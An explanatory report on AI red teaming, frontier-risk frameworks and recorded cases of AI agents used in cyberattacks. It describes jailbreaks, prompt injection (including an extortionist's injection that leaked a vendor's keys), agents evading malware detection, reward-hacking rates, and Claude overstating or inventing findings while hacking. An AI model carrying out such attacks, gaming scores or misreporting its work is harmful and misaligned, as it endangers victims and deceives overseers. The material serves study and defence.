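# Autonomous misuse, synthetic content and other frontier AI risks, and the red-teaming methods they call for

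## What is red teaming, and how is it applied to AI?

Red teaming means probing a system as an adversary would, to find its failures before others do. Armies first used it to test their own war plans. Computer security specialists later applied it to networks and software, and AI developers began using it on their models around 2022. According to WTOP (2026), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology defines a red team as a group authorised to simulate adversarial attacks on an organisation's systems.

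### From war games to AI agents

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces red teaming, and the colour in its name, to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for its own forces and red ones for the enemy. In The Parallax's *Why cybersecurity's future may be in the hands of the devil's advocate*, Micah Zenko, who has written on the history of the practice, says the colour comes from the Soviet Red Army. By the 1960s the US military was formally using the term, and analysts at the RAND Corporation were running Cold War simulations in which a red team played the Soviet side. Such an exercise tested a plan and produced an argument that it would fail.

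With computers, a red team could attack the actual system rather than a simulation. The CyberWire recounts that in 1971 the US Air Force hired James Anderson to run "tiger teams" against Multics, an early mainframe operating system. In the 1980s the National Security Agency used red teams on classified systems. The results were harder to dispute than those of a war game because the team either got in or did not, and programmers could usually fix the flaws it found.

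Failures are often harder to define and repair in AI than in conventional software. Red teaming a generative model still includes attacks on its security, but *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) observes that it increasingly means provoking the model into hateful, biased or otherwise unwanted replies. Deciding whether a reply is harmful takes judgement, and somebody has to set the standard. The "adversary" may also be an ordinary user who provokes such a reply by accident. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) points out that many well-known weaknesses of AI systems have no known fix, and that nobody can find the cause of a failure by inspecting a model the way they might by reading source code. Often the best a developer can do is add another layer of defence around the model.

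AI red teaming also brought in testers who were not specialists. Anthropic enlisted several hundred untrained crowdworkers and told them to make its chatbot behave badly. At the hacking conference DEF CON in 2023, more than 2,000 volunteers attacked the largest language models, and the organisers accommodated novices and children. That October, an executive order by President Biden, no longer in force, defined red teaming as organised testing for weak points in an AI system, usually with the developer's cooperation, a definition that leaves almost all of a tester's decisions open.

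The most recent change is the move from chatbots to agents, which are AI models connected to tools and able to take many steps towards a goal. An agent's trajectory is the full sequence of steps, tool calls and results in one run. The main attack on a chatbot is the jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Agents also read web pages, emails and files that strangers wrote, which exposes them to prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in that material to redirect the agent. The user is normally the attacker in a jailbreak but the victim in a prompt injection. Agents give attackers more ways in and let them do more damage, as an OpenAI researcher told MIT Technology Review for *Meet GPT-Red* (2026).

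A July 2025 exercise combined traditional software security testing with newer methods for attacking AI. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, tested OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and found two conventional software flaws, which it first thought were useless to an attacker. Its team then combined them with an attack that hijacked the agent itself, a route that a test of the software alone would have missed. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the combination succeeded about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer systems that the agent could reach in that session.

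### The parts of an exercise

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) compared six early exercises, including those on GPT-4, on Microsoft's Bing Chat and at DEF CON. They found no agreement on scope, structure or criteria, and drew up a list of questions for organisers to answer before, during and after the work. Although the list dates from the chatbot period, it covers parts that every exercise has.

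Organisers first specify the target, including which version of which model will be tested, at what stage of development, and with which safeguards (measures meant to stop harmful use, such as refusal training, filters or account bans). The target is often a frontier model, a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Organisers then define the threat model, a statement of who might cause harm, with what resources, by what route and to whom. Without one, a tester cannot know whether an hour of effort is too little or far too much.

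A red team's findings depend on who the testers are, what access they have and how much time they get. Feffer and colleagues described red teams made up of hand-picked experts, crowds, or language models that attacked other models. The crowds had limited time, and some members repeatedly tested the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce. They may not have tested for harms that take longer to elicit, so a short list of findings from such an event is weak evidence of safety.

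Red teamers may test anything from an early snapshot without safeguards to the finished product. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) describe the tradeoffs in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*. Testing an early snapshot can reveal emerging abilities while the developer still has time to act, but the snapshot may perform worse than the final model and can't be used to test the final safeguards. The released product has all its safeguards in place, including monitoring and account bans, but the public already has access by then.

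The organisers also have to define failure, ideally before testing starts. Testers usually summarise the results as an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that meet that definition. The same model will have a higher rate under a loose definition than under a strict one.

The last step is to act on the findings. Feffer and colleagues ask who is responsible for the fix, how anyone will check that it works, and who gets to read the report. Disclosure varied widely across the six cases. The organisers published specific examples of harmful behaviour in only three, and in one of those they released all 38,961 attacks. Findings don't always lead to fixes. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people involved in red teaming in China and traced many of the weaknesses of red teaming there to resistance and inertia inside their organisations.

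### Capability, propensity and safeguards

Whether a model is dangerous depends on three things that a test can measure. Capability is what the model can do when someone tries hard to elicit it. Propensity is what the model tends to do when nobody is pushing it towards harm. The third is whether the model's safeguards hold against someone trying to get past them. The security company Gray Swan (2026) divides its public Frontier Hazard Tracker in much the same way.

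Developers often switch off a model's safeguards for a capability test. If a model refuses every question about breaking into a network, it scores zero, and the tester doesn't learn whether it could have answered. Testers need to know this because safeguards fail, and the model's capability determines how bad the failure will be. They therefore ask for a "helpful-only" model, which its developer has trained to answer any request, including harmful ones. When METR (2026), an independent evaluator, examined OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it received both the final model and a "railfree" version.

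Removing refusals is only one part of elicitation, the work testers do to draw out the most a model can do. Elicitation also depends on the model's tools, instructions and computing budget. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites simulated network attacks run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes) improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still improving at 100 million tokens, so a score of this kind is a lower bound on what the model can do.

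A safeguard test must be run with the protections on, and the attack must be as strong as the threat model implies. A test that uses only simple rephrasings can show only that the safeguards resist simple rephrasings. Expert testers at the same institute went further and found a single jailbreak that worked across the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had given them for GPT-5.5.

Propensity is the least settled of the three, and OpenAI's playbook expressly leaves open how outsiders should evaluate it. Testers want to see ordinary behaviour, so they normally leave the safeguards as users would find them and don't attack the model. One measurable case is reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* (2026) reports that across 25 scenarios in Gray Swan's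 tracker, the rate ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. All of these models can presumably find such flaws, but they differ in how often they exploit them.

One kind of red-teaming result cannot substitute for another. A capability test run with lowered safeguards does not show how the public product behaves, a point OpenAI (2026) makes about its outside cyber evaluations. The opposite mistake, concluding that a model is incapable because it refused, is more comfortable and probably more tempting.

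### A worked example: the bank-fraud message

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its chatbot will write a convincing message, in a bank's name, that tricks customers into giving up their passwords. (The case and all its numbers are invented. Ordinary phishing is an established threat, a harm with a known record from before these models, which keeps the example simple.)

The target is one fixed version of the chatbot as the public gets it, with its refusal training and output filter. The threat model is a lone fraudster with a free account, poor written English and no technical skill, who wants to defraud customers of a mid-sized bank. The developer hires four fraud investigators and two people with a record of finding jailbreaks to test the chatbot. Each gets an ordinary account and one working day, because the developer assumes such a fraudster would not keep trying for longer.

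The developer counts a chatbot's message as a failure if it meets three conditions: it impersonates a named bank, it asks for login details, and at least three out of five bank employees mistake it for genuine when they see it among real ones. Writing a message from a bank is not enough to count as a failure, because banks have honest uses for such messages.

The three measurements give different results. For capability, the testers use a helpful-only version and give it real bank letters to imitate. Of 50 messages, 45 meet the definition, so the model is clearly capable of writing them. For safeguards, the testers return to the public version and make 200 attempts, of which 14 succeed, an attack success rate of 7%. For propensity, they pose as honest customers, such as a bank clerk who wants a reminder about updating contact details or a marketing assistant who wants more people to click.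 They then count how often the chatbot, unprompted, adds a false threat of account closure or a request for a password. This happens once in 300 requests.

Whether a 7% success rate per attempt is low enough depends on the threat model. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of fifteen succeeds is 1 − 0.93¹⁵, or about 66%. Our fraudster needs only one good message and can send it to thousands of people, so a low success rate per attempt is not reassuring for this threat.

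Published figures can mislead in the same way. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* (2026) lists attack success rates from Gray Swan's tracker, ranging from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for an Nvidia model. UA.News describes the 94.3% as the probability of compromise across 15 different attacks. If that means the probability that at least one of the 15 succeeds, a success rate of about 17% per attack would produce it, again assuming independence. If it means the average success rate across the attacks, the model is far weaker.

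The 14 successful attempts then go to the people who maintain the safeguards. They make a fix, and the testers try again with the old prompts and with new variants, because a filter that blocks only the original 14 prompts is of little use. Developers can also use the prompts to build an automatic test for every later version. OpenAI did this with its image generator DALL-E 3. It had GPT-4 generate many more prompts like the red teamers' and used a GPT-4 classifier to check that the system refused or adequately rewrote the forbidden requests.

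### What OpenAI says its external red teaming is for

Ahmad and colleagues give four reasons to bring in outsiders. The first is to discover new risks. Testers of GPT-4o's speech mode, for example, found that the model sometimes imitated the user's own voice without being asked. The second is to stress-test safeguards. Red teamers got sexual images out of DALL-E by describing them through visual synonyms, and OpenAI strengthened its defences before release. The third is to supply expertise that a developer lacks. Scientists, for instance, judged how well the o1 models could design biological experiments. The fourth is to provide independent assessment, which should make the results easier to trust.

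Red teaming has several limits. A model may change after the test, which leaves the findings out of date. The work takes a lot of time and money. It can also harm testers, who spend their days thinking like abusers and reading the results. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) argues that employers should treat mental health support for testers as a matter of workplace safety. Findings can leak and teach attackers new methods. Testers who see a model early may gain an unfair advantage in their own research or business. And as models improve, fewer people know enough to judge whether an answer is dangerous. This last limit seems the most serious, because more money and better management will not remove it.

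OpenAI has since narrowed its use of the term. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), it reserves "red teaming" for stress tests of particular safeguards and separately lists independent evaluations, reviews of its methods and probing by subject experts. Ahmad and colleagues had included expert probing of capabilities in red teaming a year earlier, so it is worth checking which sense a company's document uses.

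Independence has been the hardest of the four purposes to achieve. OpenAI's contracts let it review and approve what outside testers publish, and METR disclosed that its post on GPT-5.6 Sol needed approval from the company's communications and legal staff. In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to let four research groups, including METR, work inside the company. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* (2026), their access includes source code, training data and conversations with staff, depending on what each evaluation needs. Mother Jones objected in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI can still withhold information from some of the assessors and choose which employees they talk to. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the objection is based on terms that the assessors themselves announced.

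## What separates a frontier risk from an established threat?

A frontier risk is a risk of serious harm from capabilities that only the newest models have. Frontier risks are hard to separate from established threats in practice, because almost nothing people fear from AI is wholly new. Criminals broke into networks and forged photographs long before language models existed, so somebody has to decide how much cheaper, faster or larger an old harm must become before it counts as a new risk.

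Whether a risk counts as frontier affects what a company may release, and when. OpenAI, for instance, reserves its strictest release thresholds for capabilities that meet its criteria for frontier risk. Autonomous misuse, in which a person has an AI agent carry out most of a harmful operation with little direction, can meet those criteria. Synthetic content (text, images, audio or video that AI has generated or substantially altered) mostly doesn't meet them, although it already causes a lot of harm.

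### OpenAI's five criteria

The test is in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for handling its most dangerous capabilities, and it draws partly on a similar framework from Meta. OpenAI tracks a capability most closely if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

1. Plausible: there is an identifiable causal path from the capability to severe harm.
2. Measurable: evaluators can build or adopt tests that closely follow the potential for that harm.
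3. Severe: there is a plausible threat model in which the harm is severe by OpenAI's definition.
4. Net new: nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of attacker using the tools of about 2021 and no frontier AI.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or it becomes inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. That is a very high threshold. A fraud that took $1,000 from each victim would need 200 million victims to do $200 billion of damage.

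The fixed baseline of 2021 matters because, if testers compared each model only with the one before it, every step could look small and they might never count the risk as new. Scale, cost and who the attacker is matter too. In 2021, an amateur working alone could not have broken into the networks of a hundred well-defended companies in a week. If a model made that possible, the outcome would be net new, even though breaking into a company's network is an old crime.

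OpenAI judges that three areas currently meet all five criteria: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It studies others as "research categories", without setting thresholds for them. A capability can be put in this group for reasons that have little to do with how dangerous it is. For example, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological capabilities there in 2025, partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.

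Long-range autonomy is in the same group. OpenAI defines it as the ability to carry out a long sequence of actions without human direction, enough for a cyberattack or something equally serious. This is the core of autonomous misuse, but OpenAI considers the threat models too immature for a tracked category. For now, it deals with autonomous attacks mainly through its cybersecurity thresholds.

### Amplifying old routes and opening new ones

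OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes two capability thresholds for each tracked area. High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, while Critical capability could open unprecedented ones. A model at the High level must have adequate safeguards before release. At the Critical level, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

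In biology, a model is rated High if it meaningfully helps a novice with only basic technical training create a known biological or chemical threat. It is rated Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole process using laboratory equipment without human intervention.

In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it removes the bottlenecks that stop attackers from working at scale, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal.

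OpenAI can require that a risk be net new and also set a threshold for amplifying existing routes only because it counts a large enough change in scale, cost or attacker as new. The line between a frontier risk and an established threat is therefore partly one of degree, and someone has to judge how large a change must be to count as new.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on GreaterWrong, argues that OpenAI has judged this badly for cyberattacks. It calls the High threshold vague and the Critical one extremely high, and warns that AI could massively strengthen human attackers before it automates their work. OpenAI's wording might still cover such attackers, since it gives automation as one way of removing bottlenecks, not necessarily the only one. But a gang that works ten times faster with a model's help, while still making the main decisions itself, would be hard to classify.

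### What changed in 2026

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which draws the line differently. It sets out how the company meets new legal requirements, chiefly California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It did not replace the older rules, which OpenAI (2026) said remained the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

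The new document sets a far lower bar for severity. It covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of property damage or losses, in a single incident. The financial threshold is at least a hundred times lower than before. Its four risk categories are cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. For cyber offence and for biological and chemical threats, the top two of three tiers repeat the High and Critical thresholds almost word for word.

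The phrase "single incident" rules out adding separate harms together, which the older definition had left some room for. Suppose a million people each lose $2,000 to cloned voices over a year. The total is $2 billion, twice the new limit, but if the frauds are separate, no single incident comes close to that limit.

In August 2026, after its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI also promised to revise the older framework (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). In late September, it was still working on a framework to codify its new practices, according to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It still applied the old thresholds to its GPT-6.2 models in November.

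### How Europe, Shanghai and the international report divide the risks

The EU's AI Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must be able to spread at scale and must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

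This definition doesn't include a death toll or a 2021 baseline. The link to high-impact capabilities partly serves the same purpose as "net new", but reach also counts, so a harm that is modest in each case could qualify by affecting a great many people. The accompanying code of practice (2025) names four risks that developers must always assess, the same four that OpenAI adopted in its governance framework. Developers must also look for other risks, including risks to fundamental rights, so sexual deepfakes might be covered.

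The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, published its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* with the consultancy Concordia AI in 2025. It sorts risks into misuse, loss of control, accidents and systemic risks, and uses "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for dangers it considers intolerable. A companion report tested models in seven areas:

- cyber offence
- biological and chemical risks
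- persuasion and manipulation
- strategic deception and scheming
- uncontrolled AI research and development
- self-replication
- collusion between AI systems

No model crossed a red line in these 2025 tests. But most crossed the yellow line, the laboratory's warning level, for persuasion and manipulation because they were effective at influencing people. The laboratory reported this in the same year that OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion.

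The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by an international panel of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has the broadest categories. It covers malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as effects on jobs and human autonomy. Malicious use includes AI-generated content and criminal activity, influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons, so sexual deepfakes and engineered pathogens appear in the same chapter. The categories can be this broad because the report is meant to inform governments, but a company deciding whether to hold back a model needs narrower ones.

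### Plausibility, performance and observed use

None of these lists shows how likely a given misuse is. Josh Goldstein and Girish Sastry proposed a method for assessing this in *The PPOu Framework* (2024). PPOu stands for plausibility, performance and observed use. The assessor takes one AI system and one malicious use and asks, in three stages, whether the system can be used for this purpose at all, how well it performs, and whether people actually use it this way.

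Each stage needs its own evidence. A single demonstration can establish that a misuse is plausible. Judging performance requires experiments that compare the system with what attackers already have. Confirming actual use requires investigations, platform data or reports from victims. All of these sources miss cases, since careful attackers try to leave no trace, so misuse may be occurring even when none has been recorded.

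Goldstein and Sastry's PPOu stages and OpenAI's criteria can rank the same harms in nearly opposite orders, because the stages concern likelihood while OpenAI's criteria mostly concern severity and novelty. A developer needs both assessments. AI phishing and sexual deepfakes pass all three PPOu stages because people do both every day. For a new pathogen designed with AI's help, an assessor has to rely on plausibility and performance, because waiting for observed use would mean waiting for the attack. OpenAI similarly notes that net-new risks may need safeguards against harms that have never happened.

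### Four cases

The table applies OpenAI's criteria to four kinds of misuse. The verdicts are judgements based on the wording of the criteria, not OpenAI's findings, and several could reasonably be reversed.

| Criterion | Phishing email | Intrusion run mostly by agents | Sexual deepfake of a private person | Personalised influence campaign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | No realistic path from one email to mass harm | Yes, through power grids, hospitals or banks | No path to harm on OpenAI's scale | Arguable, through an election or civil unrest |
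| Measurable | Yes | Yes, by testing agents on real software flaws and simulated networks | Yes, by counting what a generator will produce | Poorly: changes in opinion are easier to measure than votes or violence |
| Severe | No | Yes for critical systems, usually no for one ordinary company | No, though it can be devastating for the victim | Unproven |
| Net new | No | Yes, if a small or unskilled group can now attack at scale | Mostly no: face-swapping tools spread from 2017 | Partly: troll farms are older, but cheap tailored conversations with millions of people are not |
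| Instantaneous or irremediable | Sometimes: passwords can change, but stolen money may be gone | Yes, if systems fail or data leaks before anyone can respond | Yes for the victim, because copies keep circulating | Mostly no: it works slowly, and platforms can remove accounts |

Only the intrusion has a good claim to meet all five, and only when the target is important enough. The deepfake does irremediable harm to the person in it, but it isn't new, because people were making such images before 2021. The influence campaign has a better claim to be new, but it usually takes weeks or months to work, which gives platforms and journalists time to respond.

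The verdict on the deepfake's novelty is the most debatable in the table. In 2017 making a deepfake took some skill and many photographs of the victim, and now it may take one photograph and a minute. OpenAI counts a large drop in cost as new, so today's deepfakes arguably qualify. The severity criterion would still exclude them, because no single image causes a catastrophe, however many separate victims there are.

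### The dispute over persuasion

Persuasion, which covered much of this area, was a tracked category in the first version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in December 2023. OpenAI removed the category in April 2025 and didn't make persuasion a research category either.

OpenAI gave two main reasons. It argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, such as laws and industry standards on provenance marking (watermarks or signed metadata that record where content came from). It also said that persuasion risks did not fit its criteria, since the framework covers only severe harm. It would instead handle them through its rules for model behaviour, limits on using its products for political campaigning, and investigations of influence operations.

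The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing. He accepts that persuasion needs a response from society but denies that this lets OpenAI off the hook. He also quotes the Critical threshold from the first version, which described a model able to persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. He even put the company's reasoning to o3, one of OpenAI's own models, which recommended restoring persuasion at least as a research category. (A model's opinion is not much evidence of anything, but the recommendation was sensible.)

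The two sides seem to have different levels of ability in mind. OpenAI is right about today's political messages and fake accounts, which have not come near its definition of severe harm. However, a model that met the old Critical threshold could persuade an engineer to open a secure system, or persuade a great many people to commit violence. Nobody has shown that such a model is possible, but research categories exist for capabilities that might become severe and are still hard to measure. OpenAI's criteria explain why persuasion is not tracked, but not why it is missing from the research categories, where OpenAI put nuclear risks when they proved hard to study.

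Google DeepMind (2025), by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September of that year. Its threshold covers models that people could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, with severe harm as the likely result. Two leading developers thus made opposite decisions within six months of each other, based on much the same evidence.

In 2026, OpenAI again listed persuasion as a risk, this time under the name European regulators use, "harmful manipulation". In its governance framework, the category covers influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion. But OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory". It has set no tiers for this category and does not yet estimate the probability and severity of the harm, which it does for the other three.

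OpenAI argues that monitoring after release suits these risks better than testing before it. This is partly convincing for influence operations, because a persuasive paragraph that may be innocent on its own is not innocent when a thousand linked accounts post versions of it. But monitoring finds a campaign only after it has begun, and a developer can monitor only its own service. OpenAI has also set no threshold of manipulative ability at which it commits to delaying a release.

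### Spectacular harms and common ones

Critics complain more broadly that companies' criteria favour spectacular harms over common ones, and persuasion is one example. In March 2023, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues made a more general version of this complaint in response to an open letter calling for a pause in AI training. They objected that the letter focused on hypothetical dangers and left out the harm AI systems were already doing.

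By this argument, OpenAI's criteria can include a harm that would strike thousands of people at once, even if it has never happened, but exclude one that strikes the same number separately, week after week, because it fails the test for severity or speed. Under these criteria, the number of sexual deepfake victims, who are mostly women and girls, could grow tenfold without bringing any model closer to a threshold.

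The criteria may also suit the companies, because a limit on catastrophes may not affect any of their products for years, while a strict limit on common harms would affect all of them. When OpenAI adopted its criteria in 2025, it said that even without safeguards, its most advanced models were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity.

OpenAI replies that the framework's high bar is meant to make sure the worst risks get enough attention, and that other parts of its safety work deal with lesser harms. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) supports the second point. It reports tests on self-harm, violence, sexual content and eating disorders, with separate standards for users under 18, as well as tests of how agents respond to requests to commit fraud.

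A second reply is that societies usually learn to handle common harms by living through them, as courts, schools and platforms adjust to accumulating cases. They may not get a second attempt after a catastrophe, so it makes sense to set the rules for catastrophic risks in advance. The GreaterWrong post applies similar reasoning within the tracked areas. It predicts that people will notice small-scale misuse before large-scale misuse, and a developer that runs the model on its own servers can then withdraw it.

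These replies justify a special regime for catastrophic risks, but they explain less well why common harms should have no comparable threshold. In the Astra document, OpenAI mostly compares the model's scores on everyday harms with those of earlier models. Improvement is welcome, but the public can't tell from it how bad a result would have to be to stop a release. The suspicion that catastrophic thresholds place no burden on companies now looks weaker, because one such threshold delayed a major model in 2026.

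### How the line moved in August 2026

OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. On August 7, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model still in development. It had concluded this the night before, based on a few days of internal evaluations and expert assessments. By September 1, OpenAI had determined that Astra met the Critical threshold, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) named Astra as the first model to do so.

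"Cannot rule out", the wording of the August statement, is a lower standard of proof than "has reached". OpenAI acted before it had shown that the capability existed. Acting this early is sensible when the harm can't be undone, but it also means some announcements of this kind will be false alarms.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. OpenAI suspected the score was inflated because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, so it built a new test from 20 flaws made public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In trials led by experts, it also built an attack on a well-defended browser that took control of the computer when the browser opened a file.

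OpenAI retired two tests it had used to identify High capability because models had become so good at them that the scores were no longer very informative.

OpenAI's response was less drastic than its rules might suggest. Its 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. In August, OpenAI paused the work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements, stopped some training for two weeks and continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It released the model on September 3, less than four weeks after the first announcement, after concluding that the safeguards were sufficient. Because some work continued, it is debatable whether this was the halt the framework requires.

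In November, both GPT-6.2 models met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, according to OpenAI findings quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Two more of OpenAI's models now had an ability that the company had defined as opening an unprecedented route to severe harm. However many models acquire such a capability, it remains net new compared with the tools of 2021, which is a good reason to keep that year as the fixed baseline.

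Protections against a frontier risk are less fixed than those against an established threat. If a rival releases a model with High or Critical capability and no comparable safeguards, OpenAI's rules allow the company to adjust its own requirements. It must first establish that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival.

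## What has been seen of autonomous misuse and harmful synthetic content?

People have been using AI agents to do most of the work in real cyberattacks since at least September 2025. Nearly all the public evidence of this comes from AI companies, which can see what their users ask for and choose what to publish. The record on harmful synthetic content is broader, because fake images and articles usually end up in public, where charities, journalists and fact-checkers can count them.

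### An espionage campaign run mostly by AI

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that a group of hackers was using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into organisations' networks. It named the group GTG-1002 and attributed it to the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

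The hackers had built a framework that split each attack into small technical tasks and handed them to separate copies of Claude. Taken alone, each task looked like routine security work. The hackers also told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. The framework collected the results, determined which stage came next and ran several attacks at once. It relied mostly on open-source tools that professional testers use.

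People chose the targets, then stepped in mainly to approve moving from scouting a network to attacking it, to authorise the use of stolen credentials and to decide which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for 1 to 4 hours to find a flaw, build an attack on it and get inside, while the operator spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing the findings and giving approval. In another, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours copying and sorting the contents of a database, and the operator spent 5 to 20 minutes.

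Anthropic estimates that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. It inferred this from the pace, volume and pattern of requests, but it doesn't explain what it counted. In those two examples, the operators accounted for only about 3% to 5% of the working time but a far larger share of the decisions that mattered.

While hacking, Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. It reported credentials that didn't work and "discoveries" that were already public information. The operators had to check everything, which Anthropic regards as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

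Outsiders have little to check this account against. Anthropic named no victims and published no technical indicators, such as network addresses, that would let other companies look for the same intruders in their own records. The US non-profit MITRE has an entry, *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, in its widely used catalogue of attackers' methods, but it does not seem to be independent confirmation, because every technique in it rests on a single source, apparently Anthropic's own report. MITRE is also more cautious about the culprit, describing a "likely" Chinese connection, whereas Anthropic states as fact that the Chinese state sponsored the group.

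### Spies, extortionists and a lone activist

A year later, Anthropic was finding criminals and individual activists working the same way. Its September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. This time Anthropic included technical indicators for many of the cases.

One group, GTG-20006, automated the work of rewriting malicious software once defenders learn to recognise it, which used to take spies a lot of labour. Its AI agents watched whether security products were detecting its software and, when one did, altered and rebuilt the software until the detections stopped. The people involved mostly adjusted the agents' instructions, although they still chose each target. Anthropic thinks that, "at least in theory", attackers can now get round new detections faster than defenders can develop them.

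Anthropic links the group to Russian state espionage and has identified more than 20 of its targets, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, including ministries, embassies, think tanks and defence companies. The group copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and stole the development software for a drone's vision system. It took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa. It also compromised at least three hotel Wi-Fi providers to reach particular guests. Microsoft had described that method in July 2026, which gives this part of the account some outside support.

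The extortion cases moved faster. Anthropic suspects that several of the criminals were affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. One of them downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for access keys that developers had left in the code. Another broke into a software company and stole data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The same attacker also copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In another case, the attackers went from one stolen developer token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

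Another extortionist, GTG-50020, first sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for data stolen from a single victim. It then planted instructions in an AI vendor's automated testing system that caused the system to reveal the vendor's access keys, which is a real case of prompt injection. Over four days, it attacked about 30 AI companies to try to reach an unreleased Claude model, but did not succeed.

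The activist is probably the most telling case, because this French-speaking hacker worked alone. The hacker used stolen AI keys to run a month-long campaign against European political parties, media organisations and think tanks, and broke into at least 14 of the 42 organisations on the target list. The stolen data included about 140,000 records that revealed people's political opinions. The hacker also built a search engine on the dark web where anyone could search by name for people affiliated with the targeted movement.

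None of these attackers needed a technique new to defenders. The case for treating these attacks as a frontier risk therefore depends on their scale and on who can now carry them out, both of which OpenAI's "net new" criterion includes. None of the cases comes near OpenAI's threshold for severe harm. But Anthropic found no misuse of its most capable models, the Claude Fable and Mythos classes, in any of these operations, so the cases show only what people have done with weaker models.

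Anthropic adds that more autonomous attacks are not necessarily more harmful. In several of the most serious intrusions, a person directed every step. Even in the most automated operations, people kept control of choosing targets, reviewing the results and turning stolen data into money.

### What 832 banned accounts show

Anthropic picked these cases because they were notable and new, so they can't show what ordinary misuse looks like. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Anthropic researchers Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed a broader sample of 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026.

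The researchers summarized what each account had done, then matched the activity to MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. The catalogue sorts attackers' methods into 14 tactics, or broad goals such as getting in, hiding and stealing data, with hundreds of techniques under them. The researchers recorded 13,873 observations covering all 14 tactics and 482 techniques. The sample is not random, because they kept only the banned accounts whose activity they knew in enough detail to map.

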